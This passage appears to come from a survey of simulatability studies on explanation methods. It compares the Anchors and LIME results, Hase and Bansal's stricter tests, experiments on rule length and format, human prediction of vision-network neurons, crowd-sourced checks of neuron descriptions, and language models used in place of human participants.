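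### The Anchors study

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors, their rules for explaining single predictions, with LIME, which gave scores for up to five input features. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict the outputs of models for income, re-arrest after prison and questions about two pictures. They told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

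| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct if answered | Re-arrest: answered | Re-arrest: correct if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered. On the two pictures, they were right 93% and 99% of the time, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation.

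However, they answered less often. Multiplying the two columns for each task gives roughly the share of all test inputs that students predicted correctly. For re-arrest, this share was 53% with no explanation, 46% after two LIME explanations and 43% after two anchors. For income, the shares were 44%, 71% and 54%, in the same order. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they could make a reliable prediction, which is useful for deciding when to trust a model but is different from being able to predict it in general.

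The students may also have relied on more than the rules. Anchors for similar income models applied to only about 8% to 11% of people on average, yet the students answered 43% of the questions after seeing one anchor. Either that anchor was unusually broad or the students used their own knowledge.

### A stricter comparison

Hase and Bansal required people to answer every question and balanced the test inputs between each network's correct and incorrect predictions. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classed film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted income from a table of census data.

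Besides LIME and anchors, the study tested prototypes (a similar known example), decision boundaries (a series of small changes that reverses the output) and a combination of all four. Students made predictions before and after seeing the explanations. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

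| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
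| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, those for LIME on income and for prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. But the study was too small to show that explanations don't help. For anchors on income, for example, the interval runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6.

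Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Students in the Anchors study could skip the questions their rules didn't cover, while Hase and Bansal's students had to guess. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal also showed only 16 explained examples and didn't choose anchors to complement each other. Students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some reported having trouble remembering them.

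Another problem with anchors is that they may not apply to an altered input. The network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network classed it as negative. The anchor covers only inputs that contain "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. Across all methods, only seven of 13 answers to this question were right.

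Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combination of methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve students' predictions. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, 21 of 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, whereas Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME higher average ratings on both tasks.

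Both studies are evidence about the models of their time. Hase and Bansal's income network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and their review network was 81% accurate. As networks become more accurate, people who know the right answer can predict most outputs without an explanation, so a useful test has to focus on the errors the network still makes.

### The length and format of rules

Other experiments test how well people can read rules, regardless of whether the rules match a network. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rule sets by hand about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. An example is "IF calm, or rainy and grumpy, THEN dairy or vegetables". They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed practice questions. The table shows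 the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers:

| Change to the rule set | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each THEN part | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of defining and naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. For the number of lines and items, the paper's text reports a significant effect only for food, but the printed p-values are significant only for medicine.

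The rule sets had two to ten lines, not counting any separate definitions. If each extra line kept adding a second, finding the right one among ECLAIRE's 1,219 rules for capital letters would take about 20 minutes.

Shortening rules by naming intermediate concepts can slow people down. People were faster when a concept's definition appeared inside the rule than when they had to look it up on another line. But each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved little space. A concept that appears in 50 rules might be worth defining separately, especially if readers already know it. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made logic programs faster to simulate.

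None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues believe the effects appeared in response time instead because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some errors. People made more mistakes, and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, when judging the effect of an altered input than when predicting an output. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 study of house-price models in which longer explanations did make accurate prediction harder.

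The format of an explanation also matters. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them in a credit-scoring task. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which people described a classifier's boundaries faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered list, where a rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

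*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) shortens rules by letting one condition accept several values. In a quiz for 70 students, reading these rules and making two predictions took less than half as long as with two older methods. The students were as accurate with these rules as with the best of the other methods, although two predictions per model is a small test.

### Predicting neurons from example images

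The largest human study of neuron activations asked people to predict how strongly a neuron activates instead of what the network outputs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons in nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new photographs activated it more strongly, a task where guessing would score 50%.

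People were correct about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Synthetic images, generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, were less helpful. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about a million to 400 million images, but neither larger networks nor larger training sets made neurons easier to predict. Neurons in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest.

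The score of 80% comes from an easy test in which the two photographs were the most extreme in the data set. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell close to chance. Neurons that were easy to predict in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues consider the harder test fair because activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak that would suggest a second kind of behaviour. This doesn't rule out a second trigger, because a neuron that fires strongly on dogs and more weakly on wolves could have equally smooth activations.

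These are image networks from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how well people would predict the responses of neurons in current language models. But the test would be a good check on Cammarata's claim that retraining made nearly all the final-layer neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) easy to interpret.

### Checking descriptions beyond the strongest activations

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested written descriptions of neurons. Raters saw a description and 15 photographs, and marked the photographs that showed the described concept. The team then estimated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations across all 50,000 photographs in a standard test set.

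Having three people check every photograph would cost about $600 for one description. The team reduced the cost in two ways:

- They mostly showed photographs that were likely to affect the correlation, such as those on which the neuron fired strongly and SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, detected the concept. They then reweighted the results to correct for this selection.
- They combined the raters' marks with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept most of their marks would be mistakes.

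With two raters and 90 photographs, each description cost $0.72. Testing five methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The table shows the average correlations, with and without SigLIP's estimates:

| Method | ResNet-50, raters only | Vision transformer, raters only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | Vision transformer, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
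| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but there are two reasons for caution. The method chooses its descriptions with SigLIP, which also helped select the test photographs, even in the "raters only" columns. Members of the team also developed three of the five methods, including the top two.

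Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did well because it fits the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models and focus on the strongest activations, so their descriptions can be too narrow.

All the correlations are low, partly because raters make mistakes and each description names only one concept. Even a correlation of 0.24 means the description accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The raters also never predicted what the neuron or the network would do.

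### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a model in their place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs and measures how much explanations improve the second model's accuracy. It relies on earlier evidence that such scores correlate with how useful people find explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare verbal descriptions of feature rankings with the reasons a language model itself gives.

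No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared rules, activation-based explanations and feature rankings on the same prediction task, either with people or with language models. The closest is *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which has no rules and no human participants. It compares concepts extracted from a network's activations with LIME's word scores and written reasons. Four language models used these explanations to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The study extends *ConSim* (2025), which introduced simulation tests for such concepts.

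Explanations brought gains for three of the four language models, with the clearest gains from concepts. These gains were small compared with the variation between experimental settings, and the fourth model showed the opposite pattern. The differences were largest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

The language models seem to have mostly solved the classification task themselves. The classifier got half of the test inputs wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Yet with only the task description and class names, and no explanation, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The quality of the explanation also sometimes made little difference. On a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and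 "dentistry", and another with "professor" and "faculty". Both led to an average score of 71.2%.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every real concept method because it revealed what the anonymous labels meant, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. The language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task better without them.
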